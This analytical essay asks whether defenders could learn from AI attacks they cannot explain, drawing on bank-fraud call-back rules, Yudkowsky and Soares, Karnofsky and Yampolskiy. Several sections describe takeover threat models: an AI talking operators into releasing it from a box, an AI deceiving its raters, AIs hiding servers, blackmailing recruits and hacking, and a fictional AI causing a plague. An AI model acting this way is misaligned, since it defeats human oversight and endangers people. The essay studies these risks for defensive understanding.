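# Attacks beyond human understanding, and whether defenders can still learn from them

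## The question and the terms it needs

An attack beyond human understanding is one whose workings people cannot reconstruct even after it has done its damage. The idea comes from writing on the risks of advanced AI, and it matters because defenders usually rely on understanding an attack afterwards. A bank, an army or a software company rarely foresees the attack that hurts it, but investigators later work out what kind of attack it was, and the organization then guards against the whole kind. Some writers on AI risk expect this process to fail against a superintelligence, whose methods might be so foreign that people could not tell what it had done to them. Others reply that any attack has to go through matter, machines, money or people, and that defenders can study and strengthen those routes without following the attacker's reasoning. Whether people could learn from an early defeat is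 part of a wider open question, which is whether a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend) would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, counts that wider question among the points left unproven by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

The argument over whether defenders can learn from attacks they don't understand can be confused with a related one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in its essay *AGI Ruin* that "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". If the first serious attack kills everyone, nobody remains to learn from it. This is true even of an attack that people could easily understand, like the release of an ordinary pathogen. The dispute about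 learning therefore concerns attacks that leave defenders alive and able to act, such as a theft, a sabotaged plant, a partly failed attempt, or an early move in a longer campaign.

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, including planning and invention. Published definitions differ mostly in strictness. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, requires better performance than any human on every cognitive problem. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement from MIRI, requires AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Since September 2026, an executive order has required US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a use that has little to do with either definition. Under the order, a program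 that sorts an agency's mail is "super intelligence", although it is nowhere near a superintelligence in the sense used here. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the change leaves existing legal definitions alone for now. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, gives the term's usual meaning as a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities.

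### A faked phone call

An ordinary fraud can help explain the remaining terms. Late on a Friday, a bank clerk takes a call from someone who sounds like the finance director of a company that has banked there for years. The caller asks for $400,000 to be sent to a new supplier before the weekend, and the clerk sends it. On Monday the real finance director calls to ask where the money went.

The mechanism of an attack is the chain of causes by which it works. In this case the fraudster might have taken recordings of the director from a conference, fed them to a voice-cloning program, found the supplier's name in a stolen email, and phoned when the clerk was tired and alone. A channel is a physical, digital or institutional route that an attack must use to have an effect, such as a network link, a laboratory order, a payment or a person's decision. The fraud went through a phone line, then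 the clerk's decision, then the payment system.

The bank could block the number that the call came from. That is an instance-level fix, a defence that stops only a repeat of the attack already seen, and the fraudster can get around it with a new SIM card. The bank could instead require the clerk to hang up before any large payment and ring the customer on a number the bank already holds. Making that rule is class-level learning, which means drawing from one attack a defence that also stops other attacks of the same kind. The rule works however the caller persuaded the clerk, whether with a cloned voice, mimicry or bullying, because the clerk ends up ringing a phone that the fraudster does not answer. Hardening a channel means changing it in this way, so that fewer attacks can pass through it, whoever devised them.

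Banks use this rule, and it predates the widespread use of some attacks it now guards against. IC3's *Business E-mail Compromise*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, repeats advice from 2015 to confirm transfer requests on previously known phone numbers, never on numbers in the request. The notice describes fraudsters who posed as suppliers, chief executives and lawyers, and one call-back can expose any of them. Deepfakes, meaning media that criminals make or alter with AI, became a common complaint later. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, saw banks report more suspected cases from 2023 on, often involving forged identity documents. U.S. Bank still recommends calling a trusted executive back on the official number when an urgent request seems to come from them, which doesn't require knowing how voice cloning works.

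The call-back rule doesn't cover every kind of request, and some fraudsters began asking companies for employees' tax forms instead of money. IC3 heard from victims who had spotted and avoided the payment version of the scam but fell for this one, because what they had learned applied to payments and payroll records left by a different channel. The rule's value therefore depends a good deal on how broadly the defender defines the class of attacks. It also depends on the bank's own records, since a fraudster who first changes the customer's phone number on file will receive the call-back. For this reason, Allied Solutions (2026), in a risk alert on call-centre fraud, lists call-backs to numbers that have been unchanged for at least 30 days. A persuasive caller might also talk the clerk out of calling back, which is one reason to want U.S. Bank's further safeguard, that no single employee can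 request, approve and execute a transfer.

A good rule also has to be applied. IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) counted about 305,000 incidents worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023, and by IC3's figures this kind of fraud still cost victims $3 billion in 2025. Those totals don't distinguish firms that never adopted call-backs from firms whose call-backs failed.

Software makers draw much the same distinction. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), from a Google team that hunts for security flaws, calls a patch correct if it ends all exploitation of a flaw, and comprehensive if it applies the fix everywhere the flaw's variants occur. Many patches don't meet these standards. Stone (2022), writing for the same team, looked at 18 zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix, discovered in the first half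 of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that the makers had already patched. In two cases, one in Windows and one in the Chromium browser code, the makers had blocked the path that the demonstration exploit took but left the underlying fault in place, and attackers reached it by another path.

Much of the dispute also depends on the term "characterize". To characterize an attack is to describe it well enough to say what class it belongs to, which may not involve explaining how it works. Suppose the clerk cannot say why she agreed, and no recording of the call survives. The bank may never learn how the caller persuaded her. It still knows that an employee released a large sum because of an incoming call that nobody checked, which is enough to justify the call-back rule.

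### Three ways of not understanding an attack

When people say that nobody would understand what a superintelligence was doing, they may mean any of three things. Defenders might fail to predict an attack, fail to recognize it as dangerous when shown the plan, or fail to explain it after it has happened.

Failure to predict is the failure with the largest literature. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes an agent whose possible strategies we cannot all hold in our minds. His example is a strong chess program facing a novice, who cannot imagine everything the program might play. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treats cognitive uncontainability as another name for unpredictability, the inability to predict an AI precisely and consistently. Yudkowsky points out that even an AI less competent than a human could surprise us by searching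 among options that humans handle badly, so unpredictability need not be a sign of greater intelligence. People usually fail to predict attacks on them, but this does not prevent them from understanding an attack afterwards. The beaten novice can go back over the moves, find the fork in which a knight attacked king and queen at once, and watch for forks next time. The program will probably win again, but it will be less likely to win with that fork.

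A deeper failure is being unable to recognize what a plan does even after seeing it. Yudkowsky imagines showing the sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century, who would not see it as a way to cool a house because they do not know the relevant physics. He calls an agent that can win by such means strongly cognitively uncontainable. MIRI holds that humans cannot look at the output of a sufficiently advanced AI and determine whether its consequences will be good. If that is right, reading a plan before carrying it out gives little protection. After the event, though, inspectors have facts that the sketch did not give them. An eleventh-century household with a working air conditioner would notice that the room was cold, that hot air came out of the far side, and that the cooling stopped when somebody cut the cord. They would know how to stop it without knowing why it worked.

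An attack threatens learning after the fact only if defenders still can't explain it once the harm is plain. MIRI's essay comes close to asserting such a failure when it says of an attack on human minds that "even if you saw its strategy you would not understand why that strategy worked". That sentence follows a version of the air-conditioner example, in which people see a design in advance, so it could mean either that people would not recognize the attack beforehand or, more strongly, that they could not explain it even in hindsight. The example supports the first claim well enough, but it supports the second much less, because people can learn things from a running air conditioner that they can't learn from a drawing.

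The difference matters for surprise. Axelrod (1979) observed in *The rational timing of surprise* that an attacker who relies on a cracked code, a double agent or a new weapon can usually achieve surprise only by risking exposure of that means. Exposure harms the attacker only if the victim can tell what the attack exposed, so the attacker can reuse a trick that the victim cannot characterize.

### The pessimistic argument in three steps

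With the terms in place, the case for expecting defenders to stay helpless comes down to a short chain:

- (a) After the attack, its mechanism stays unexplained.
- (b) Without the mechanism, defenders cannot name the class that the attack belongs to.
- (c) Without the class, they cannot harden the right channel.

If all three hold, defenders can make instance-level fixes at best. Suppose the bank discovers on Monday that the $400,000 is gone. There was no phone call, the ledger records no transfer, and no employee did anything unusual. The managers do not know whether to retrain the clerks, replace the software or distrust the ledger, and whatever they choose may have nothing to do with how the money left.

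Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. For example, people may be able to reconstruct from the evidence an attack they could not have foreseen, as the novice reconstructs the lost game. The claim that the mechanism stays unexplained is false for such attacks. How many of a superintelligence's attacks would be like this is a factual question, and the answer may differ between attacks on computer networks and attacks on human minds, because machines keep logs of what happens in a network but not in a mind.

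Computer security provides real support for the link from mechanism to class. Stone calls root-cause analysis, the work of finding the underlying fault, "generally a pre-requisite" for finding a flaw's variants, and the half-fixed flaws of 2022 were patched without reaching the root cause. But a class of software flaws is a group of similar faults in code, and it is hard to search for similar faults without having seen the original. The bank instead grouped frauds by a step they all required, a clerk releasing money on an unchecked request, so it didn't need to know how the fraudster persuaded the clerk. Whether defenders need to know the mechanism therefore seems to depend on whether they group attacks by how they work or by a step they all must pass through.

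Defenders can also sometimes harden a channel before they have any class of attack in mind. Some banks told IC3 that they held international transfers for an extra period to verify them, and Allied Solutions lists a mandatory delay, for example 24 to 48 hours, before a first payment to a new destination. Such a delay gives the real customer time to object to a fraud that nobody at the bank has ever classified, but every honest customer has to wait as well. Delaying everything an unexplained attack might have used would soon stop the bank from functioning, and it would not help if the money left by a route that nobody thought to slow down. On this view, naming the class helps mainly because defenders can then put the burden on one channel and leave the rest open.

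The argument needs all three steps, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gave each step an even chance, assuming the ones before it, would put the whole argument at one in eight for a given attack. That figure is only an illustration, and it understates the risk to defenders in one respect, because an attacker with many methods to choose from needs only one for which all three steps hold. Defenders also aren't safe just because a step fails, since the makers of Windows and Chromium could explain the flaws they patched and attackers still came back through them.

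## The argument that a superintelligence's methods would stay unexplained

The claim that nobody could explain a superintelligence's attack, even afterwards, comes mainly from Yudkowsky and Soares. They come close to making it in Yudkowsky's 2015 entries for Arbital, MIRI's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, and "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There they write mostly about plans that people fail to imagine, or would not recognize if they saw them beforehand. They say much less about attacks that have already happened, and Yudkowsky lists that case among his open questions.

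### The air conditioner

How much an agent can surprise people depends partly on where it acts. Yudkowsky points out that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because the game is small enough for people to play perfectly too. This stops being true if the player can act outside the game, because the real world offers far more options than a three-by-three grid. He imagines a program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

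Strong cognitive uncontainability depends on an agent knowing facts that its opponents don't. In a second version of Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, a person in the tenth century wants to cool a house. They might suggest building it somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. Even if they somehow came up with the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not expect it to work until they learned how pressure relates to temperature and that electricity can drive a compressor.

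An AI might be uncontainable in this sense in biology but not in tic-tac-toe. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect uncontainability in at least some fields. First, some fields are rich and only partly explored. His main example is human psychology, which seems to have many unknown pathways, and the known ways of exploiting it have often surprised people. Second, past generations had large gaps in their knowledge. People in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, and he asks why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

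The point about psychology is better evidence that a superintelligence's methods would surprise people than that they would stay unexplained. A list of surprising psychological tricks contains only tricks that somebody noticed and described, so it doesn't show whether there are others that people could never identify.

Some fields, however, are very well understood. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry with great precision and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so Yudkowsky thinks that even an arbitrarily clever agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. This knowledge helps investigators as well as forecasters. If the gold in a vault turns out to be lead, investigators can rule out a chemical change and look for whoever opened the vault.

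Yudkowsky's other reason for doubt is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of older civilizations in a universe with so much room for them. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, visitors could have come from much farther away, and their absence would be even stranger. Their absence is therefore some evidence that such powers don't exist. Yudkowsky calls this evidence weak, and it bears only on abilities that would be visible across space, not on abilities such as perfectly persuading a bank clerk to make a transfer.

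### Watching the machine run

In Yudkowsky's wording, somebody shows the sketch "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked". The example depends on both conditions, because a household with a running machine could experiment with it as well as cut the cord. Someone might carry the machine to the barn, find that it does nothing there, and conclude that it needs whatever comes out of the wall of the house. The household could then stop a fan, a heater or an electric drill by pulling the cord, without understanding any of them. This is class-level learning without a known mechanism, though it would fail against a machine with a battery.

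An air conditioner is easy to study, though, because it runs all day in plain view and nobody designed it to fool the household. An attacker would choose something harder to study. Suppose a hostile visitor from our time hides a strong radioactive source in the wall of an eleventh-century house. The source makes no noise, and the people who sleep beside the wall fall ill over the following weeks.

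The villagers would probably decide the house was unlucky and leave it. They would have little reason to search the wall, since people fell ill for many other reasons and the sickness began some time after the visitor had gone. Leaving would be an instance-level fix, which wouldn't protect them if the visitor hid the next source in the church. The cause is hard to find because the sickness is delayed and resembles ordinary disease, and a visitor of average intelligence could arrange both. So the gap between eras supports the claim that attacks would stay unexplained if they are quiet, slow and rare. It supports the claim much less for attacks that are loud or that the attacker has to repeat, because each repetition gives defenders another chance to see what changes when they interfere.

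### Attacks on human minds

In item 36 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky extends the example from machines to the human mind. He argues that people understand the brain very poorly and that it is already open to odd influences, such as optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania, and afterimages (the spots that linger after a bright light). A superintelligence might not be able to beat a person at a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, but he expects it to win in a field as complicated and poorly understood as the mind. He expects it to do so by "magic", a strategy that people could see without understanding why it worked.

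Yudkowsky uses this to argue against boxing, the proposal to keep an AI on an isolated computer and let it communicate only with its operators. If the AI can talk an operator into letting it out, the box has failed, whether or not investigators could later explain what happened to the operator. Item 36 contains no separate argument about whether they could.

Some of his examples are things that people could describe and work around long before anyone explained them. Anyone who has glanced at the sun knows what causes the spots and how to avoid them. In a familiar illusion, arrowheads make one line look longer than another of the same length. The lines still look unequal to people who know about the illusion, but measuring them with a ruler shows that they match. A procedure can protect people even when their perception is still fooled, much as the call-back rule protects a clerk who can't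 tell a cloned voice from a real one.

Mania is a harder example, because people in a manic state often don't think anything is wrong with them. Usually a friend or a doctor notices. But if an AI could produce a message that altered the judgement of everyone who read it, including investigators, nobody could report the harm, and defenders wouldn't know there was an attack to explain. Yudkowsky raises a version of this worry elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*, where he points out that an AI in training can earn good ratings by deceiving or corrupting the people who rate it. The essay doesn't establish that such a message is possible, and the likelihood of such an attack depends partly on evidence about AI persuasion.

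### The Aztecs and the cavalry

*Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's mostly sympathetic review, quotes the main passage of "We'd Lose", where Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would attack with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible". They compare the result to the Aztecs facing guns. They think it is easy to predict that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but hard to predict how. Quirk adds that the AI has many separate routes to victory and needs only one, so finding one scenario implausible doesn't rule out the others.

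The passage is about surprise. The authors suppose that the AI finds something the laws of physics allow but people have overlooked. They don't suppose that it breaks those laws, an objection that *We'd Lose*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, lists among those the chapter answers. After the attack, people know it is possible. Someone who has faced a gun once knows that it kills at a distance, in the direction it points, and can take cover without knowing anything about gunpowder. The comparison may also exaggerate how foreign Spanish equipment was to the Aztecs, since a participant in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes Spanish armour as similar to theirs, but better.

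*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes another of the book's military comparisons, which pits a cavalry regiment from 1825 against a modern army. The regiment would lose quickly, but an army can be hopelessly outmatched and still understand much of how it is being beaten. The regiment's officers knew about artillery and exploding shells, so they would recognize a good deal of what was killing them, even if a guided missile puzzled them.

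The technology that Yudkowsky and Soares describe on the book's website is also understandable. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they expect an AI to build machines on the scale of molecules, and they use examples from biology to explain why. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they can double their numbers in less than a day. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, follow instructions in RNA. Yudkowsky and Soares think a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many of the next century's inventions but would not have been "totally helpless", because people can sometimes work out a technology long before anyone can build it. In 1959, when large computers still ran on vacuum tubes, the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that the contents of all the world's books could fit into a speck of dust.

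The book's examples don't directly support the claim that a superintelligence's methods would stay unexplained, but they don't refute it either. Nobody can describe a weapon that is beyond human understanding, so the book could only include intelligible ones, whatever a superintelligence would really use.

The book's long story about an AI called Sable is better evidence of what the authors have in mind, because in fiction they could have made the defenders as baffled as they liked. According to Kraus, intelligence agencies in the story detect Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI when Sable starts a plague that lasts for years. The defenders know roughly what is happening but are wrong about who is doing it. They could still learn from the attacks, since repairing a software flaw or securing a laboratory works against both hackers and AIs, but their mistake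 stops them from looking for Sable and switching it off. Kraus finds the mistake implausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, when the story opens.

### Missing knowledge and missing capacity

The Aztecs, the cavalry and the tenth-century householder all lacked knowledge that they could have learned. A child from the tenth century who grew up in the twentieth would have learned about compressors as easily as anyone else. Yudkowsky stresses that the people on both sides of that gap belonged to one species, which suggests that a gap between people and a superintelligence would be worse. That may well be true, but because both sides were human, comparisons between human eras can't show us what it is like to face a method we could never learn.

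Yudkowsky gives the example of a chimpanzee that comes across an air conditioner. No amount of teaching will get the chimpanzee to understand how pressure relates to temperature. He asks whether a superintelligence would have power that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen it, but he doesn't answer. He allows one trivial exception, which is that people could use external storage to simulate, rule by rule, another mind that did understand. They would carry out the steps of an explanation without understanding it themselves. Whether anything is beyond human explanation in principle is a question for philosophy and mathematics, but an attack could stay unexplained for practical reasons even if humans could in principle understand it.

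Even the chimpanzee can learn that the room is unpleasantly cold and stay out, and perhaps that pulling the cord brings the warmth back. It is much less likely to work out that other machines with cords have the same weakness, or that shutting down the power station would stop them all. So the chimpanzee lacks much more than an explanation of the mechanism. People would be in its position only if they lost the ability to group similar events and to test their guesses by intervening, and the example gives no reason to think that facing a superintelligence would take those abilities away. A pessimist can answer that our ways of grouping attacks may be as crude compared with a superintelligence's options as the chimpanzee's are compared with ours. We would then fix what looked like the weakness and leave the real one open.

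Lacking knowledge can do as much damage as lacking the capacity to understand. The attacker won't teach its victims, so they would have to make the discoveries themselves. People needed about nine hundred years to get from the eleventh century to the air conditioner, while a campaign of attacks could be over in a week. Yudkowsky is fairly optimistic about what people can learn with time or help. In *AGI Ruin* he supposes that a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work, would let people build a safe superintelligence in perhaps six months. He evidently thinks people could follow ideas a century ahead of their own, but his complaint is that nobody will give them the textbook.

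Another AI might write the explanation. Kraus reports two objections that Yudkowsky and Soares make to relying on AI help: people would not know how to steer such systems well enough to keep them on our side, and people can't tell which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right. The second objection has less force for explanations of past attacks, because defenders can test an explanation by using it to predict what will happen when they cut a particular link in the attack, and then cutting that link. The first objection remains, because an AI that was not on our side could give an explanation that passed every such test but left out the part that mattered.

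### The authors' own case against mystery

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people could eventually understand intelligence, partly because claims that something is beyond understanding have a very poor record in science. Their example is vitalism, the belief that chemistry and physics could never account for living things, which the physicist Lord Kelvin still defended in 1903. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that things that happen repeatedly usually have a regularity that people can find. Fire burned in similar ways in many places, and people eventually explained it, whereas last week's winning lottery numbers have no such pattern.

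The same reasoning applies to attacks. A superintelligence that uses one method many times gives defenders a pattern to find, but one that never repeats itself may not. The paper adds that people can understand what fire is without being able to say which fragment of a log will become the first ember. This is close to the difference between characterizing an attack and knowing every step of its mechanism. The paper also points out that people understand all the relevant principles at work in Deep Blue, the chess computer that Yudkowsky uses elsewhere as his example of a machine whose moves people can't predict. At least in chess, a machine can be both unpredictable and explainable.

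All this counts against the idea that a superintelligence's methods would stay unexplained forever, but less against the idea that they would stay unexplained long enough to matter. According to the page, scientists took hundreds of years over some puzzles, and ChatGPT might stay hard to understand even after decades of study. The page also says that the book's core arguments don't depend on whether people can understand intelligence, because a superintelligence could kill us either way. That is right, so the book's wider case loses little if the methods can eventually be explained.

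### The first critical try

Learning from an attack also requires survivors, even if the attack is easy to understand. *AGI Ruin* gives an example that most readers can follow. An AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and it bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory. Its products copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and hide in people's bloodstreams until a timer runs out, when everybody dies at once. If anyone survived, police could trace the orders and the payments, and governments could start screening such orders.

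In item 3 of the essay, Yudkowsky argues more generally that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that is capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, and he thinks that with unlimited retries they would work out which ideas were sound within a hundred years, but he expects them to get no retries. The book makes the same argument in a passage that Quirk quotes, which divides time into a "before" and an "after". People can test their ideas only before the AI is powerful enough to kill them, and those ideas then have to work the first time.

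Critics mostly dispute how sharp that division is. In *More Was Possible*, Collier argues that if AI improves continuously, people will get more than one try, because they can learn from systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump in ability, but Collier thinks they do. Kraus also finds no clear reason to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI that could kill everyone.

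If the critics are right, people will probably survive some early attacks, and being able to explain them will matter a great deal. But those attacks won't be representative. An AI that could judge its own chances would hold back its best method until it expected to win, and the risk of exposure that Axelrod described is another reason to wait. The early attacks would then come from weaker or less patient AIs, and what people learned from them might not carry over. Yudkowsky warns of this in *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that more capable systems will have new options and that problems may come back after a first patch suppresses them.

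### Takeover by ordinary means

Even if defenders could eventually explain a superintelligence's methods, much of the risk would remain. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could overthrow humanity by outnumbering it.

Training a large AI takes far more computing power than running one. Karnofsky uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasting framework and assumes that an AI able to do nearly any remote worker's job arrives around 2036. He estimates that its developer could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky notes that a later date would make the numbers larger,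 so an earlier one would presumably make them smaller.

Karnofsky argues that the AIs would first secure some computers of their own, in case people tried to switch them off. They might use promises or blackmail to recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or they might make a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. From there they could develop weapons and break into computer systems around the world. Blackmail, fraud, hacking and biological weapons all predate AI, and investigators know a good deal about each.

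Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and that they coordinate, including many of the AIs that people are counting on for help. His argument does not depend on the defenders failing to understand the attack. He thinks the full scale of the threat could remain ambiguous while the AIs became strong enough to make governments hesitate to attack them, so defenders might understand the early moves quite well and still fail to act. He compares the warning signs to those before a civil war, when people can go from peace to fighting very quickly. A bank facing enough fraudsters could know exactly how the fraud worked and still have too few clerks to call everyone back.

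## What philosophy and mathematics say about the limits of explanation

Yudkowsky's chimpanzee could never learn how an air conditioner works, and he left open whether people would be in the same position with a superintelligence. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks people are already in that position with some questions. He calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to a theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand the theory. More data would not help such a mind, because the obstacle is how it is built. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, people can grasp things that monkeys can't, and McGinn sees no reason to think that people can grasp everything.

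His own candidates are old philosophical problems, such as how the brain produces consciousness and what free will is. Defenders would rarely need to solve any of them. An anaesthetist can't explain how the brain produces consciousness, but knows which drugs take it away and for how long. So a mind that can't grasp a theory can still have a good deal of control over what the theory explains.

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view to McGinn's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he claims that people can explain anything that has an explanation. He calls people universal explainers, and he thinks an AI would be one too, with no difference in kind between its understanding and ours. Part of his case is that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch told Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*,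 that his own computer falls short of this ideal only because its memory is finite and it will eventually break down. He argues that if a superintelligence were ahead of us only in speed and memory, people could make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong raise several objections in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. One is that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory and must accept any program, but nobody can wipe and reload a brain, so some built-in feature of human thought might restrict us forever. Another, which Yudkowsky also raises, is that people can carry out steps without understanding them. The commenter could have followed the rules of Boolean logic in kindergarten, but wouldn't have known what they were for or been able to work out a forgotten rule again. This objection matters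 more for whoever has to invent the call-back rule than for a bank clerk, whom the rule protects even if she doesn't know why it exists. A third is that people couldn't notice a thought they were unable to have, so they can't know that they are universal. For the same reason, nobody on McGinn's side can give an example of a truth that people can't think of.

### Explanations that arrive too late

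Even if Deutsch is right, defenders may not get an explanation in time to use it. In his account, people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticizing the guesses, which can take a long time. He told Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that the reach of human knowledge is unlimited, but that nothing guarantees the survival of civilization or our species, though he thinks people are guaranteed to be able to survive.

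Suppose an attacker strikes once a week, each time by a new method, and a team of investigators needs six months to explain one attack. After a year the team has explained two of the 52 attacks. With 26 such teams, the defenders could keep up, but each explanation would still arrive half a year late, after some 25 further attacks. A late explanation helps only if the attacker goes back to an old method or the defenders can use it to guard against methods they haven't seen yet.

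Defenders can often tell what class an attack belongs to long before they can explain it, as the bank could with the faked call. How quickly they can do this therefore matters more to them than whether people are universal explainers.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some explanations would remain out of reach even if people had unlimited time. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He calls a decision incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it. He expects advanced AI to make decisions of both kinds.

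Yampolskiy's main example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed every fact and every weight in the network would be exact, but it would mean nothing to the applicant. Giving only the two most important facts would make it readable but leave out the other 98, which also contributed and without which the decision might have been different. The problem is much worse in large networks. Yampolskiy describes decisions that depend on billions of factors, and reading a billion numbers at one per second, without sleeping, would take about 32 years.

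An applicant usually just wants to know what would have changed the answer. If the network refuses an application and then approves the same one with a higher income, the applicant has learned something true and useful, even though it falls far short of Yampolskiy's standard. Defenders similarly want to know what would have stopped the attack, and they can often find out by changing one thing at a time.

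Yampolskiy offers several mathematical arguments for his claims. The first uses the pigeonhole principle, that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two must share a hole. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more, so a person can't have a separate mental state for each state of such a mind. Yampolskiy concludes that people can never fully understand it. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who says people therefore could not sort out what happens when an AI's interests conflict with theirs. But people regularly understand a system without having a separate mental state for each of its states. A one-gigabyte memory chip has 2 to the power of about 8 billion possible states. No engineer could go through them all, but one can still find out why the chip failed.

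Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem, which Yampolskiy also cites, shows that no agent, human or artificial, can comprehend itself by deduction, in a sense that Charlesworth defines precisely. Yampolskiy infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself. He may be right, but the victims of an attack don't usually rely on the attacker's explanation of itself. Police catch human burglars even though, by the same theorem, burglars can't fully comprehend themselves either.

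The argument from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem has a different weakness. In any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements have no proof. Yampolskiy matches an AI's decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the matching need not preserve what the decisions are about. Also, once an AI has made a decision, the record of the program's steps is itself a proof that the program produces that output, though it may be much too long for anyone to read. Gödel's theorem might still prevent people from proving beforehand that a plan will work in every possible circumstance.

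The remaining problem is mostly the length and difficulty of explanations, which Yampolskiy emphasizes in practice. He predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high, and he thinks limits on memory and attention could put the barrier much lower. He allows that people might, in theory and with infinite time, belong to the same class of computing machine as a superintelligence. Deutsch holds a similar view, and the two differ mainly over how much this theoretical possibility matters.

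Yampolskiy's demand for complete accuracy makes more sense given his approach to safety. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself, and holds that partial safety doesn't exist where humanity's survival is at stake. Complete accuracy is a reasonable standard for someone who has to approve a superintelligence's plan in advance, because a step the explanation leaves out could be fatal. But it is too strict for someone recovering from a theft, who gains from any defence that stops some later thefts.

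Yampolskiy nevertheless applies it to the aftermath of failures as well. In the 2019 paper he writes that if all we have is a black box, a system whose workings nobody can see, we can't understand why it failed or make it safer. The claim about safety is too strong, because the call-back rule makes the bank safer without anyone having to understand the fraudster's methods or the clerk's mind.

### Counting the plans that have no short description

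Yampolskiy's most exact argument treats explanation as compression. He reasons that an explanation must be simpler than the whole model behind a decision but keep everything relevant to the decision, like a compressed file from which a program can rebuild the original exactly. A short calculation shows that such compression is rarely possible.

Write each plan as a string of n bits, where a bit is a 0 or a 1. There are 2ⁿ such strings. A description that saves 10 bits or more is itself a string of at most n − 10 bits, and the number of strings that short is

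1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1.

There are 2ⁿ possible plans that are n bits long, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ descriptions that are at least 10 bits shorter. Each description can stand for only one plan, so fewer than 1 in 512 plans have a description that short. For a saving of at least 20 bits, which is less than three typed characters, the share is below 1 in 500,000. This holds for any description language fixed in advance, and greater intelligence doesn't change it. Most long plans therefore have no exact description much shorter than the plan itself. Yampolskiy writes that an AI could limit itself to plans it could explain, but it would then have to pass up some better ones.

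The calculation is correct, but it counts all possible strings, and most of those are gibberish rather than plans. An AI's plan is the output of a program, so anyone could describe it exactly by giving the program and its input. For a very long plan, that description might be much shorter than the plan, but it would tell people almost nothing about why the plan works. For example, a fairly short program can generate chess endgame databases, which are huge tables of perfect moves that often baffle experts. So a short description may be impossible to understand, and the lack of one doesn't show that people can't understand the plan.

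The faked phone call shows how little of an attack defenders need to reproduce. A standard digital phone line carries 64,000 bits per second, so a five-minute call comes to about 19 million bits. Many of them record breathing and background noise, which have no short exact description and which the bank doesn't need. If the bank sorts frauds into 1,000 classes, it can name the class of this one in 10 bits, because 10 bits give 1,024 different labels. With a million classes it would need 20 bits, however long the call is.

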